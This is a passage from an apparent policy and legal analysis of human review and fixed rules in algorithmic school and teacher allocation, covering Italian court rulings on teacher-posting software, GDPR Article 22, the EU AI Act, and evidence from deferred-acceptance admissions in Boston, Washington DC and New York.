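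Negotiation is weaker than consent, however. The OECD and Education International don't say whether a ministry may go ahead if talks fail, or who should speak for families, who have no union. The people affected by an allocation also want different things. In Sierra Leone's algorithm for placing teachers, giving more weight to schools' shortages of qualified staff would mean giving less to where teachers want to work. A teachers' union has a legitimate interest in that choice, but it isn't neutral. Appeals would still be needed even if everyone agreed on the weights, because a clerk could enter a teacher's preferences wrongly.

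### Firmer limits from the unions

Unions writing on their own go further than the joint guidelines. ETUCE (2024), which brings together Education International's European members, opposes leaving high-stakes decisions to AI, such as admissions and the hiring and evaluation of teachers. The NEA, a US teachers' union, says that high-stakes decisions must rely primarily on human expertise and judgement. The main reason is professional autonomy. ETUCE believes that teachers lose control over a technology as it becomes more automated, and that they should decide when its use is appropriate.

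It is unclear what ETUCE's position would rule out. On Parcoursup, people arguably still make the admission decision, because the commissions rank the applicants. A strict reading would forbid Ecuador's matching of teachers to schools, even though the algorithm only combines the preferences and rankings it receives. A looser reading would only require people to set the criteria and answer for the result.

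At the Brussels conference, union members discussed using collective agreements to set clear limits on automated decisions. They also stressed teachers' right to opt out of AI systems or refuse unethical ones. A collective agreement is a stronger tool than a discussion paper because a union can often enforce it. However, it mainly protects employees. It could give a teacher grounds to contest an automated posting but would do little for a pupil refused a place by the same authority's software.

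### School funding and simple formulas

The joint guidelines explicitly cover admission and assessment, and their introduction also mentions pupils' progression and the identification of likely early leavers. They do not mention school funding. Applying guideline 8 to a funding formula is therefore a modest inference, based on the fact that the guideline covers tools that are high stakes for educational establishments and a school depends on its budget.

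Guideline 9 is harder to extend to funding formulas. A school can get human help to correct its pupil count, as Dutch schools do through DUO, but a human alternative to the formula would bring back the administrative discretion that formulas were meant to limit.

Borgonovi and colleagues, also writing for the OECD, list resource allocation among the administrative tasks that predictive software already supports. They expect such software to change who is accountable for what in a school system, and call for governance frameworks and specific accountability mechanisms for AI-assisted decisions. They also warn that false alarms from an early warning system can divert resources from the pupils who need them most, and that pupils the system misses go without help. Their remedies include regular bias audits and human oversight to validate the predictions and the interventions that follow. This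 is the most direct support for human review of allocations in the OECD's education work, but it is brief and doesn't explain how to validate a funding decision.

Vincent-Lancrin reports that digital data have allowed some countries to replace equity policies aimed at schools or neighbourhoods with policies aimed at individuals. A mistake in one pupil's record then matters more, because it can cost the school all of that pupil's funding, whereas it would make little difference to the funding of a whole neighbourhood.

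Vincent-Lancrin also views some full automation favourably. Where an institution admits everyone who meets fixed criteria, admission could be fully automatic. A Korean system that transfers pupils' records between schools and on to universities saved an estimated $237 million a year, according to a 2010 cost-benefit analysis. In open admission, students don't compete for places, so an official can usually correct a mistake without taking anything from another student.

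The OECD's 2026 work again stresses human oversight, but of generative AI. Its *Digital Education Outlook* (OECD, 2026) supports putting human judgement, feedback and oversight at the centre of AI use. The OECD's *Event Agenda* for a March 2026 meeting includes a session on using generative AI in admissions and other administrative work while keeping strong human oversight. Neither statement is about dividing a school budget.

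Another problem is that the OECD AI Principles may not cover simple formulas. The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Dutch score may meet this definition, since CBS built the model from past test results. England's formula probably doesn't, because officials choose the rates and the software only multiplies and adds.

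ETUCE's definition is much wider, covering any "software, algorithm, or mathematical technique" that works towards objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. Education International's *Technology, artificial intelligence and the future of the teaching profession* (2024), a resolution of its world congress, avoids the problem by demanding transparent algorithms in all systems relating to education. The wider wording fits the reasons for review better, because a school loses the same amount of money to a bad formula whether or not the formula counts as AI.

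### Who has to answer

The OECD AI Principles apply to every sector, including education. As an OECD recommendation, they are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them commit politically to doing their best to carry them out. Under the Principles, AI systems should have safeguards such as a capacity for "human agency and oversight". That phrase replaced "human determination" in the 2024 revision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The new wording is arguably weaker, since a person can oversee a process without determining its result.

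People harmed by a system's output should receive enough information to challenge it. It should also be possible to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This second provision applies to whole systems, so a ministry could use it to suspend a faulty admission program, but a parent could not necessarily use it to reverse a single refusal.

The accountability clause covers "AI actors", meaning everyone actively involved in building, deploying or running a system. They should answer for its proper functioning according to their roles, and keep track of data, processes and decisions so that they can respond to inquiries. In the Dutch scheme, CBS, the ministry and DUO could all be AI actors if the score counts as AI. The clause would divide responsibility among them without identifying who answers for a bad result to which all three contributed. It also doesn't specify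 who may make the inquiries, so the Principles don't provide the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

Since 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has asked its member states to ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts, but they remain ultimately responsible. UNESCO also wants individuals to have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and to be able to take their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. In education, it calls for strict requirements on systems that assess learners' abilities or predict their behaviour, although it doesn't specifically address school funding.

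| Text | Who has to act | What an affected person can expect | Who calls them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and Education International guidelines | Education authorities or other relevant bodies | Timely human help, sometimes a human alternative | Not named |
| OECD AI Principles | All AI actors, according to their roles | Information with which to challenge an output | Not named |
| Borgonovi and colleagues | Policymakers and schools | Human checks on predictions | Not named |
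| ETUCE | Governments and companies | A high-stakes decision not left to AI | Oversight bodies, with unions taking part |
| UNESCO | An identifiable person or legal entity | Reasons, and a member of staff who can correct the decision | Oversight authorities, such as data protection authorities |

All five favour transparency and some form of human oversight. They differ most on what happens after something goes wrong. The OECD texts, for example, do not identify a body that could make the Dutch ministry justify its 15% threshold to a school that objects. UNESCO suggests types of authority and lets each country choose.

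Few governments have settled such details. In an OECD survey (Boeskens and Meyer, 2025, cited in Borgonovi et al.), 26 of 32 jurisdictions mentioned AI in their digital education strategies. Only eight of those strategies included specific AI initiatives, and binding rules on its use were rare.

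## The case for a legal right to human involvement

The OECD and UNESCO texts are not legally binding, so a teacher or family who gets a bad result usually can't enforce them in court. Supporters of a legal right want the law to guarantee a person who can check the result, explain it and change it. Judges could then annul a decision, award damages or order an authority to disclose how its software works. Under a stricter version of the right, an authority may not leave such decisions to software at all. Italian teachers have been testing both versions in court for about ten years.

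### The Italian teacher postings

In 2015 Italy's education ministry began hiring large numbers of permanent teachers under a law known as the "good school" reform. It used software to post the new teachers, and again in 2016 to handle transfers. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, describe the program as an expert system, meaning that it applied if/then rules people had written in advance and did not learn from data.

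The law required each teacher to rank all the provinces in the country, and the ministry to go down that list in order until it found a suitable post. In *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, described a group of teachers from the province of Bari who had asked for upper secondary schools. In September 2015, in phase B of the plan, they got lower secondary posts in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, colleagues who ranked below them got jobs in their own subjects and home province.

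The order of the phases may explain part of this. Suppose Carla ranks above Dario and both want to work in Bari. In phase B the only vacancy in Carla's subject is in Milan, so she gets Milan. Phase C then creates a post in Bari, but Carla already has a job, so the post goes to Dario. Each phase follows the ranking, yet the lower-ranked teacher gets the job they both wanted. The judges could not establish whether this was the cause, because nobody could tell them how the program had assigned the posts.

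Teachers' representatives had already tried to find out how the program worked. *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships* (Marongiu, 2023) reports that the ministry gave a union a memo in ordinary Italian describing the program's steps. In 2017 the Lazio administrative tribunal in Rome ruled that the union was also entitled to the source code. An expert needs the code to check whether a program does what such a memo describes. Only people with a direct interest in a particular program have this right, so the code does not become public.

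The Lazio tribunal rejected the Bari teachers' claim in December 2016. On appeal, in August 2017, the Consiglio di Stato ordered the ministry to look at their cases again, "beyond computer automatisms", and to offer them suitable local posts in ranking order. The regional office did so, and by the 2018/19 school year the teachers were working in upper secondary schools. This is the best evidence in the Italian cases for giving a person the power to change a result, although some of those posts may not have existed in 2015.

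In its final judgment of April 2019, the court confirmed the new postings. It thought authorities should generally be encouraged to let software make the final decision in large, repetitive procedures with verifiable data and no room for discretion, because software is quick and prevents interference by careless or dishonest officials. But the court treated the program as an administrative act, subject to the same principles as any other. Officials must exercise their discretion when they design it, and it must contain a reasonable solution for every possible case, however unlikely. Judges must be able to review the data, the program and the reasonableness of the rule.

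Nobody could understand how the ministry had assigned the posts, and the court considered that enough to invalidate the procedure. The results also looked irrational, since teachers with years of service were sent hundreds of kilometres away while less qualified colleagues got the places they wanted.

### The Lazio tribunal's stricter line

Seven weeks later the Lazio tribunal went much further in its ruling on the 2016 transfers, which it annulled. Its judgment 6606/2019 appears in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019). The tribunal repeated a 2018 ruling of its own that an authority may not hand over a procedure, however large or complicated, to an impersonal mechanism, which cannot evaluate individual cases. It held that an algorithm could "never" secure the guarantees in Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure, such as taking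 part in the process and receiving reasons. Without reasons, the tribunal said, neither the teacher nor a judge can follow how the authority reached its decision.

The argument about reasons is stronger than the argument about impersonality. An authority that knows the rules and the data can give reasons for the output of an if/then program. An official who refuses to explain a decision leaves a teacher just as uninformed as an unexplained program does. Taken literally, the tribunal's position would also forbid a program that only adds up points for degrees and years of service, since such a program evaluates nothing.

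In December 2019 the Consiglio di Stato upheld the tribunal's result in a similar case, but for different reasons. The judgment, *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), concerned teachers whom the software had moved further from home although their chosen provinces had vacancies. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply its own instructions turned into mathematics. The judges replied that the ministry had assumed the program matched the law when it should have proved this, at least by explaining the instructions and how the program worked. They declined to apply every detail of the 1990 law to software, and saw no reason to limit software to decisions that involve no discretion.

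The ministry also lost on a point that had little to do with the software. Support teachers, who work with disabled pupils, had to stay in that type of post for five years. The 2015 law waived a three-year restriction on changing location for teachers who already had permanent jobs, but no waiver covered the five-year rule, which kept support teachers from transferring to ordinary posts. The court found this unequal, and software that worked perfectly would still have applied the rule.

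### Three principles and an answerable authority

In the same judgment, the Consiglio di Stato drew three principles from European data protection law. One of these, knowability, gives people the right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The authority must also translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand, so publishing the code is not enough. The software supplier can't refuse disclosure on grounds of confidentiality, since it accepted the need for transparency when it provided its product for use by a public authority.

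Non-exclusivity means that when a decision significantly affects someone, the process must include a person who can check, validate or refute the automated result. Non-discrimination means that even a transparent algorithm with human involvement must not have discriminatory effects, so an authority may have to correct the input data. For example, a ranking that rewarded uninterrupted service could disadvantage mothers who had taken leave. The court set out this third principle without finding discrimination in the case before it.

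The judges held that the public authority with the legal power to decide is answerable for the result. It must be able to verify that the outcome is logical and lawful, and the decision must always be legally traceable to it. In the teachers' case, that authority was the ministry, regardless of who wrote the program. This settles who has to appear in court, but not who inside the ministry was at fault, which is a matter for theories of responsibility.

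Non-exclusivity is hard to reconcile with the court's enthusiasm for software that leads "directly to the final decision". One way to do so is to require a person who can intervene when something looks wrong, without requiring anyone to read every file. However, the court doesn't specify in the judgment how many cases a person must examine. The teachers won because the procedure was opaque, and the outcome didn't depend on non-exclusivity, so the two judgments support a right to an explanation more strongly than a right to a human decision.

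Galetta and Pinotti wrote that Italy had no general law on automated administrative decisions in 2023, and estimated that authorities mostly didn't tell people when they used software to make them. A 2025 law on artificial intelligence now allows public bodies to use AI only to support decisions, and makes the person who decides solely responsible. But the law covers only AI, which may not include programs made of if/then rules.

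### Supply teachers and the choice of court

The next wave of cases concerned supply teachers, whom Italy ranks by points in each province to fill vacancies for the school year. Under the 2020 rules, teachers chose posts in person or through a delegate. In 2022 the ministry computerised the whole procedure. They now list the schools they would accept, and the software assigns posts in several rounds as vacancies appear, up to 31 December.

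Suppose Giulia, Marco and Sara rank first, second and third, and Giulia lists only schools A and B. In the first round the only vacancy is at school C, so it goes to Marco. Then a post opens at school A, which Sara also listed. The ministry's software resumes the ranking just below Marco, the last person it placed, and gives the post to Sara. Giulia gets no post that year, although she has the most points and asked for school A.

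The ministry defended this by arguing that Giulia had given up her place in later rounds by not listing every school with a vacancy. According to Serra (2026), in *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell'aspirante alla supplenza*, the ministry said that reassignments would otherwise never end and would paralyse the start of the school year. Courts in Venice, Asti, Messina and Rome accepted its approach, while courts in Turin and Catanzaro rejected it. Navilli (2025), in *L'assegnazione degli incarichi nelle graduatorie provinciali per le supplenze*, sided with the ministry and concluded that the software complied with the ministerial order.

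Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, settled the question in June 2026 in *Sentenza n. 18156/2026* (2026). It held that a teacher who leaves a school off the list gives up only that school and keeps her place in the ranking for the schools she did choose. The judges weren't persuaded by the argument about delay, because a computerised system can easily find the next person entitled to each post. The ministry had already reworded the rule in February 2026, but the old wording had governed four school years.

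A right to have an official review Giulia's file would not have helped her, because the official would have had to apply the ministry's reading of the rule. She needed a judge with the power to reject that reading. Going to court is also slow. The teacher whose case led to the 2026 ruling had lost a post for 2022/23. By the time the first court decided her case, that school year was over, so it awarded her damages instead.

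A human check could have worked better in a case from Rome. A teacher received her first-choice post only until the arrival of a competition winner, for whom it was reserved. The competition ran late, so the post became available for the whole year. By her account in the Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 1463/2023* (2023), the algorithm passed over her and gave the post to a colleague with a much lower score. The court found a gross error, recognised her right to the post and awarded damages, according to Rivellini (2023), who adds that it left the legal nature of the ministry's liability unclear. Any official who compared the two scores could have noticed the error. Such mistakes can be expensive. In September 2026, La Tecnica della Scuola's *Perde la cattedra a causa dell'algoritmo e va a lavorare al supermercato* reported an award of €24,000 to a teacher who had lost a post because of the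 algorithm and gone to work in a supermarket.

Teachers also have to find the right court. In May 2023 the Lazio tribunal decided that the use of the supply-teacher software was an act of an employer, and sent a teacher who had challenged it to the ordinary courts, which hear employment cases. The Tribunale di Catanzaro (2023) explains that the right court depends on what the teacher asks for. Administrative courts hear requests to annul a general administrative act, while ordinary courts hear requests to recognise one teacher's right and can disregard an unlawful act in that teacher's case. The Consiglio di Stato didn't examine jurisdiction in the Bari case because the ministry hadn't raised it on appeal.

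Marongiu points out that two sets of courts can now review the same algorithm and may treat it differently, although employment judges may be quicker and more attentive to individual rights. This division between courts roughly follows the difference between individual and systematic error, but a single claim can expose both. The Corte di Cassazione's ruling came from one teacher's employment case, and it dealt with the rule that applied to everyone only because an appeal court referred the legal question to it.

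### When a score counts as a decision

The Italian principles draw on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article applies to simple rules as well as machine learning, so it covers the Italian posting software.

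Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human intervention to be one of them. The Consiglio di Stato's principle that a human contribution must always exist therefore goes further than the article. Most allocations in public education rest on legislation, so a pupil's rights may depend on what the national education law provides. According to the regulation's preamble, automated decisions of this kind should not concern children, but a preamble only guides interpretation.

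In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an authority to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having one body calculate a score and another formally decide. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and the agency answered that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, neither body would have to explain, because the agency would say that it had not decided and the lender would not know how the agency had produced the score.

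The ruling concerned contracts, so applying it to schools is an inference. Suppose a company calculates dropout risks for a district, and staff offer tutoring to every pupil who scores above 0.70 and almost nobody who scores below it. Under the court's reasoning, the score itself could count as the decision, and the company would have to comply with Article 22 even though a teacher signs the list. The argument is much weaker if staff regularly depart from the scores after reading pupils' files. The pupil would also have to show that not being offered tutoring affects them significantly.

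In February 2025 the same court clarified what an explanation must contain, in a case about an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract. It held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. This protects the person less than the Italian position, under which a supplier to the state can't rely on confidentiality at all.

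### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, including those with any of four uses in education. One use is to determine admission or "to assign natural persons" to educational institutions at any level. The others are to evaluate learning outcomes, to assess the level of education a person should receive or can get access to, and to detect cheating in tests. Systems used for recruitment and important decisions about workers form a separate high-risk category.

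A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. Most software that scores pupils or applicants does this, so its supplier could rarely rely on the exceptions.

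The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The school or authority that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell those affected that it is using the system. Before first use, public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, recording who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work.

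A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the Act gives them no right to have someone reconsider the decision. The overseer must be able to override the output, but the family can't require the overseer to look at their case. To seek a review, they have to rely on Article 22, an appeal under education law, or a court.

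None of the high-risk duties apply to schools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date for uses such as education and employment to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A pupil who starts secondary school in 2026 could therefore be near the end of it before the Act covers the software that placed them. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

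### Three allocation systems under the Act

The high-risk rules cover software only if it is an "AI system" and has one of the listed uses. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The table applies these tests to a score that directs money to schools, a rule that places pupils by distance, and a points ranking like the Italian one. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on these examples.

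| System | Is it an AI system? | Does it assign a person? | High-risk under the AI Act? | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score that funds schools | Yes, if machine learning produced it; unclear for simple statistics | No, it moves money | Probably not | Weak, because the money goes to a school |
| Distance rule that places pupils | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Applies if no person meaningfully decides |
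| Points ranking that posts teachers | Probably not | Yes, but as employees | Probably not | Applies if no person meaningfully decides |

The risk score is the most likely to count as AI, but it doesn't fit the listed high-risk uses. The money goes to a school, and no pupil is admitted, placed or given a different level of education as a result. Some scores might not even count as AI. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude certain uses of established statistical methods, including linear regression, from the definition. The Dutch disadvantage score, with its starting value and fixed deductions, looks much like a linear regression. A ministry might therefore have no duties under the high-risk rules for a score that moves millions of euros between schools.

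The distance rule plainly assigns children to schools, but measuring a route and sorting a list involve no inference, because officials wrote the whole rule. An optimiser like the one parents went to court over in Gothenburg is harder to classify. It searches among many possible arrangements, but people chose the goal and the method, and the Commission's guidelines exclude some traditional optimisation techniques.

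A teacher ranking fits more naturally in the employment category than in the education category, which is about learners, although a teacher sent to a school is literally a natural person assigned to an educational institution. If a ministry trained a model on past appointments and used it to rank applicants, the system would almost certainly be high-risk, and it could not use the exceptions because it profiled the applicants. The if/then program that sent teachers hundreds of kilometres from home would probably not count as high-risk, because it was too simple.

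The Act's definition therefore depends more on the type of technology than on the harm. One reason is that rules written by people are easier to inspect than rules a model has learned, and Marongiu argues that machine learning is much harder to reconcile with Italian duties to give reasons. But simple rules are easy to inspect only if the authority discloses them, and the Italian ministry did not disclose its rules until judges intervened.

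### Canada, the UK and Houston

Canada's federal government avoids the problem of definition with its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems based on simple rules. A department fills in a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting the effects of its decisions are. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. If Canada applied this to schools, a term of tutoring might fall on a lower level and a refused school place on a higher one, because a child can't easily get back a year spent at the wrong school. But the directive binds only federal bodies, and the provinces run Canada's schools.

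The UK loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22. Authorities and companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a pupil's health or ethnicity. Authorities and companies can therefore use software to decide first and involve a person on request, much as an admission appeal works, but people who don't realise something has gone wrong will not ask.

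In the United States, Houston's teachers relied on the Constitution, which forbids public bodies to take away a person's liberty or property, including some public jobs, without due process of law. The Houston school district scored teachers on the growth in their pupils' test results and could dismiss those who scored badly. SAS, the vendor that calculated the scores, kept its software secret. In May 2017 a federal judge refused to throw out the teachers' claim that this secrecy denied them a fair procedure. Without the code and data, they had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly.

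The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would require paying the vendor to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge treated this as a reason for more scrutiny, since an error anywhere could affect many people.

The ruling let the claim go to trial without deciding it. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional arguments, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The two sides settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. As in Italy, the teachers made progress by attacking secrecy. A pupil would find their argument harder to use, because a family usually has no constitutional entitlement to a particular school.

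### A human in name only

All these rights have an obvious weakness. If the law requires a human decision, an authority can appoint somebody to click "approve". An official who confirms 3,000 school places in a ten-hour day has 12 seconds for each, yet the authority can say that no decision was solely automated. Families may be worse off than under full automation, because they lose the safeguards of Article 22 without gaining a real review.

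Lawmakers and judges have tried to close this gap by looking at what the person does. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's 2025 Act similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Consiglio di Stato also asked for a person able to refute the result.

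In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber, which had removed drivers from its platform after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the company had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and held that the drivers were entitled to information about the automated decisions. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can count as the decision even though an official at another body signs the letter.

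The remaining difficulty is proof, because a parent sees only the letter of refusal and can't know whether the official spent ten minutes on the file or ten seconds. The law can require the authority to prove that the review was real. The Amsterdam judges required this of Uber, and the Consiglio di Stato similarly made the ministry show that its program matched the law. An authority would then need records of who reviewed each case, what they saw, how long they took and whether they had ever changed a result.

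## The case for fixed public rules with little room for exceptions

A legal right to human involvement assumes that a person who can change a result will tend to improve it. Many economists who design school admissions doubt this, because a place that an official gives to one child is usually taken from another. They would prefer that people debate the rules in public, before anyone knows which children will gain, and that officials then apply those rules identically to everybody.

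Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, complained that many American districts had guidelines for admission but no explicit procedure, which invites selective interpretation. They cited two court cases. In Mississippi, a district refused a pupil's transfer under an unwritten policy, and the state's supreme court said that such a refusal would be "arbitrary and capricious". In Wisconsin, a district turned a pupil away for lack of space after admitting three others despite the same limit. An appeal court held that the district couldn't make the exception three times and then refuse it to a fourth pupil without explanation. Each exception may have seemed harmless on its own, but together they gave the next family grounds to claim one too, and the district had no rule for when to stop.

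### Deferred acceptance with three pupils

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez recommended two procedures, one of which is deferred acceptance. Ecuador uses it to place teachers, and New York, Boston, Paris and Chile have adopted it for pupils.

Schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Pupils A and B prefer X, then Y, then Z, while C prefers Y, then X, then Z. The law or the district sets the priorities, which might reflect siblings and distance. The priority order is B, C, A at X and A, C, B at Y.

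| Step | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B apply to X, C applies to Y | X holds B and rejects A; Y holds C |
| 2 | A applies to Y | Y holds A and rejects C |
| 3 | C applies to X | X keeps B and rejects C |
| 4 | C applies to Z | Z holds C |

Nobody is left without a place, so the placements become final: B at X, A at Y and C at Z.

C gets the last choice on the list, but the district can fully explain why to C's parents. X and Y each admitted a pupil who has higher priority at that school than C does. Economists say such a result has no "justified envy", because no pupil prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, meaning that no pupil can do better by listing the schools in a false order. A lost nothing by trying X first, because Y was only holding C provisionally.

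Boston's former procedure was just as public but had neither property. In each round, schools assigned seats permanently, starting with pupils who had listed them first. With the same three pupils, B gets X and C gets Y in the first round. Y is then full when A applies, although A has the highest priority there. A could have had Y by listing it first. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that some Boston families were much better than others at predicting which schools would fill up. Some children went unassigned who could have had a place with a better-planned list. Publishing a rule therefore doesn't make it fair, and reviewers also have to ask how families will respond to it.

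Boston's old procedure had an advantage over deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance uses only the order of a family's choices, so it treats a family that badly needs a school the same as one that slightly prefers it. Under the Boston rules, a family could show how much it wanted a popular school by risking its first choice on it. Che and colleagues explain that this can raise average satisfaction in theory, if families rank the schools alike and lotteries set the priorities. But it helps only parents who understand how to rank schools strategically. Che and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which people with lower cognitive ability were more likely to end up at worse schools under procedures of this kind.

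### Moving one pupil

Suppose C's parents persuade an official to move C to Y, which has room for only one pupil. A then has to move from Y to the only empty seat, which is the one C left at Z. A falls from second choice to third, while Y now has a pupil who ranked below A. This creates justified envy where there was none, and the placements are exactly those that Boston's old procedure would have produced.

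The official may have listened carefully and had good reason to sympathise with C, but A's parents were not in the room. No other exchange could have helped C without making A or B worse off, because B already has their first choice.

A's parents can now ask the official to put A back. If the official agrees, C loses the place again. If the official refuses, the place has gone to whoever asked first or argued better. To make their case, parents have to know that the official has this power, find time to write or attend a meeting, and be confident enough to keep going after a refusal, and those who know the official have an advantage.

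In Washington, DC, families who want a school outside their own area normally enter a lottery, but the chancellor, who runs the public school system, could also grant transfers. In 2017 DCist reported that the city's inspector general had found that the former chancellor, Kaya Henderson, helped at least six well-connected people skip the lottery, including a deputy mayor, a former White House staffer and an old classmate. Henderson responded that there had been very few such placements, all in extraordinary circumstances, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC officials implicated in investigation on preferential treatment by former schools chancellor*.

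The inspector general did not blame the parents, and the mayor said that the deputy mayor had followed the same process as any member of the public. A council member replied that senior officials have more access to the chancellor (Associated Press, 2017). Both could be right, because people who can reach the person in charge have an advantage even when the process is open to everyone.

The city then limited these transfers to very narrow circumstances and barred public officials from requesting them. Within months, the next chancellor's child moved to a high school outside the family's area that had had 639 names on its waiting lists that spring. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Significant Activity Report* (2018) describes how it happened. The deputy mayor for education phoned a senior manager about the child and, by her own account, stressed that the rules must be followed.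 The manager didn't know the transfer policy. She felt she was expected to do something because the child's father was her boss, and she arranged the move. She answered "Absolutely" when asked whether the child had received preferential treatment.

According to WTOP's *Probe details the events that led to ouster* (2018), the chancellor and the deputy mayor lost their jobs, although the inspector general thought both had apparently wanted to follow the rules. The family never contacted the office that handles placements. A strict written rule gives little protection if a manager can enrol a child without involving the people who apply it.

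### New York before and after central matching

New York City's reform provides the best data on what happens when a central procedure replaces separate decisions by schools. Until 2003, pupils applied to up to five high school programmes. Each programme could see a pupil's whole list, and some considered only pupils who had ranked them first. Schools sent offers in three rounds of letters, and officials placed most of the remaining pupils by hand, usually near home. Some schools hid places. A deputy chancellor said a school with room for 100 new pupils might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 outside the process.

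For pupils starting in 2004, the city switched to deferred acceptance. Pupils could rank up to 12 programmes, and schools no longer saw where a pupil had ranked them. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) compared the last year of the old system with the first year of the new one.

| | 2002–03, separate offers | 2003–04, deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
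| Pupils in the comparison | 70,358 | 66,921 |
| Placed by officials at the end | 37% | 11% |
| Enrolled at a different school from the one assigned | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Average distance to assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |

Pupils had to travel further, so the study used the ranked lists to estimate how much extra distance a pupil would accept for a preferred school. On a scale from 0, where each pupil attends the nearest school with space, to 100, where average satisfaction is as high as possible, the new system scored 80 and the old one at most 35. Pupils who would probably have been placed by hand under the old system gained most, and their test scores and graduation rates rose. Two of the study's three authors had helped design the new system, but the fall in placements by hand doesn't depend on their model.

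Less discretion probably explains only part of this improvement. Rerunning the new system's applications with only three rounds of offers left about half the pupils without a place. With unlimited rounds but only five choices, the figure was about a quarter. The old system therefore failed mainly because it ran out of time, as pupils with several offers held on to places while others waited. A computer can work through thousands of provisional offers no matter who ranked the pupils.

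According to placement records, officials placed 51% of pupils from the richest quarter of neighbourhoods in the final round, compared with 21% from the poorest quarter. These figures complicate critics' claim that the old system failed children whose parents couldn't navigate it. One reason for the gap may be that many of the richer pupils had a guaranteed local school to fall back on.

New York also kept a good deal of human judgement. In the first year of the new system, 208 of the 558 programmes still assessed applicants individually, using grades, interviews or essays. Two decades later, Chalkbeat's *NYC reformed high school admissions 20 years ago* (2024) listed essays, auditions and interviews among the requirements. People now make these judgements before the match, so a school can't decide on a pupil after seeing who else has accepted.

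After the match, pupils who were unhappy with their school could request another on a paper form, with a written reason, and officials decided case by case. About 7% did so in the 2004–05 school year, according to *Match or Mismatch* (Narita, 2015). At least 70% of them asked for a school they had originally ranked below their assigned school or left off their list, mostly because they had learned more about the schools. Narita estimated that a central algorithm for this second round would produce more than twice the benefit of the officials' decisions.

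This is good evidence that a rule can handle changes of mind better than officials can. However, Narita measured how well the results matched families' wishes on average, and that average would barely change if an official gave a place to one child with an urgent medical need.

### Formulas and bargaining over money

The argument for fixed rules also applies to school budgets. The OECD's *School resources* recommends well-designed formulas because they are transparent and efficient, and notes that schools need stable, predictable funding to plan. Local governments rely more than central ones on officials' discretion, adjustments to past costs, and bidding and bargaining.

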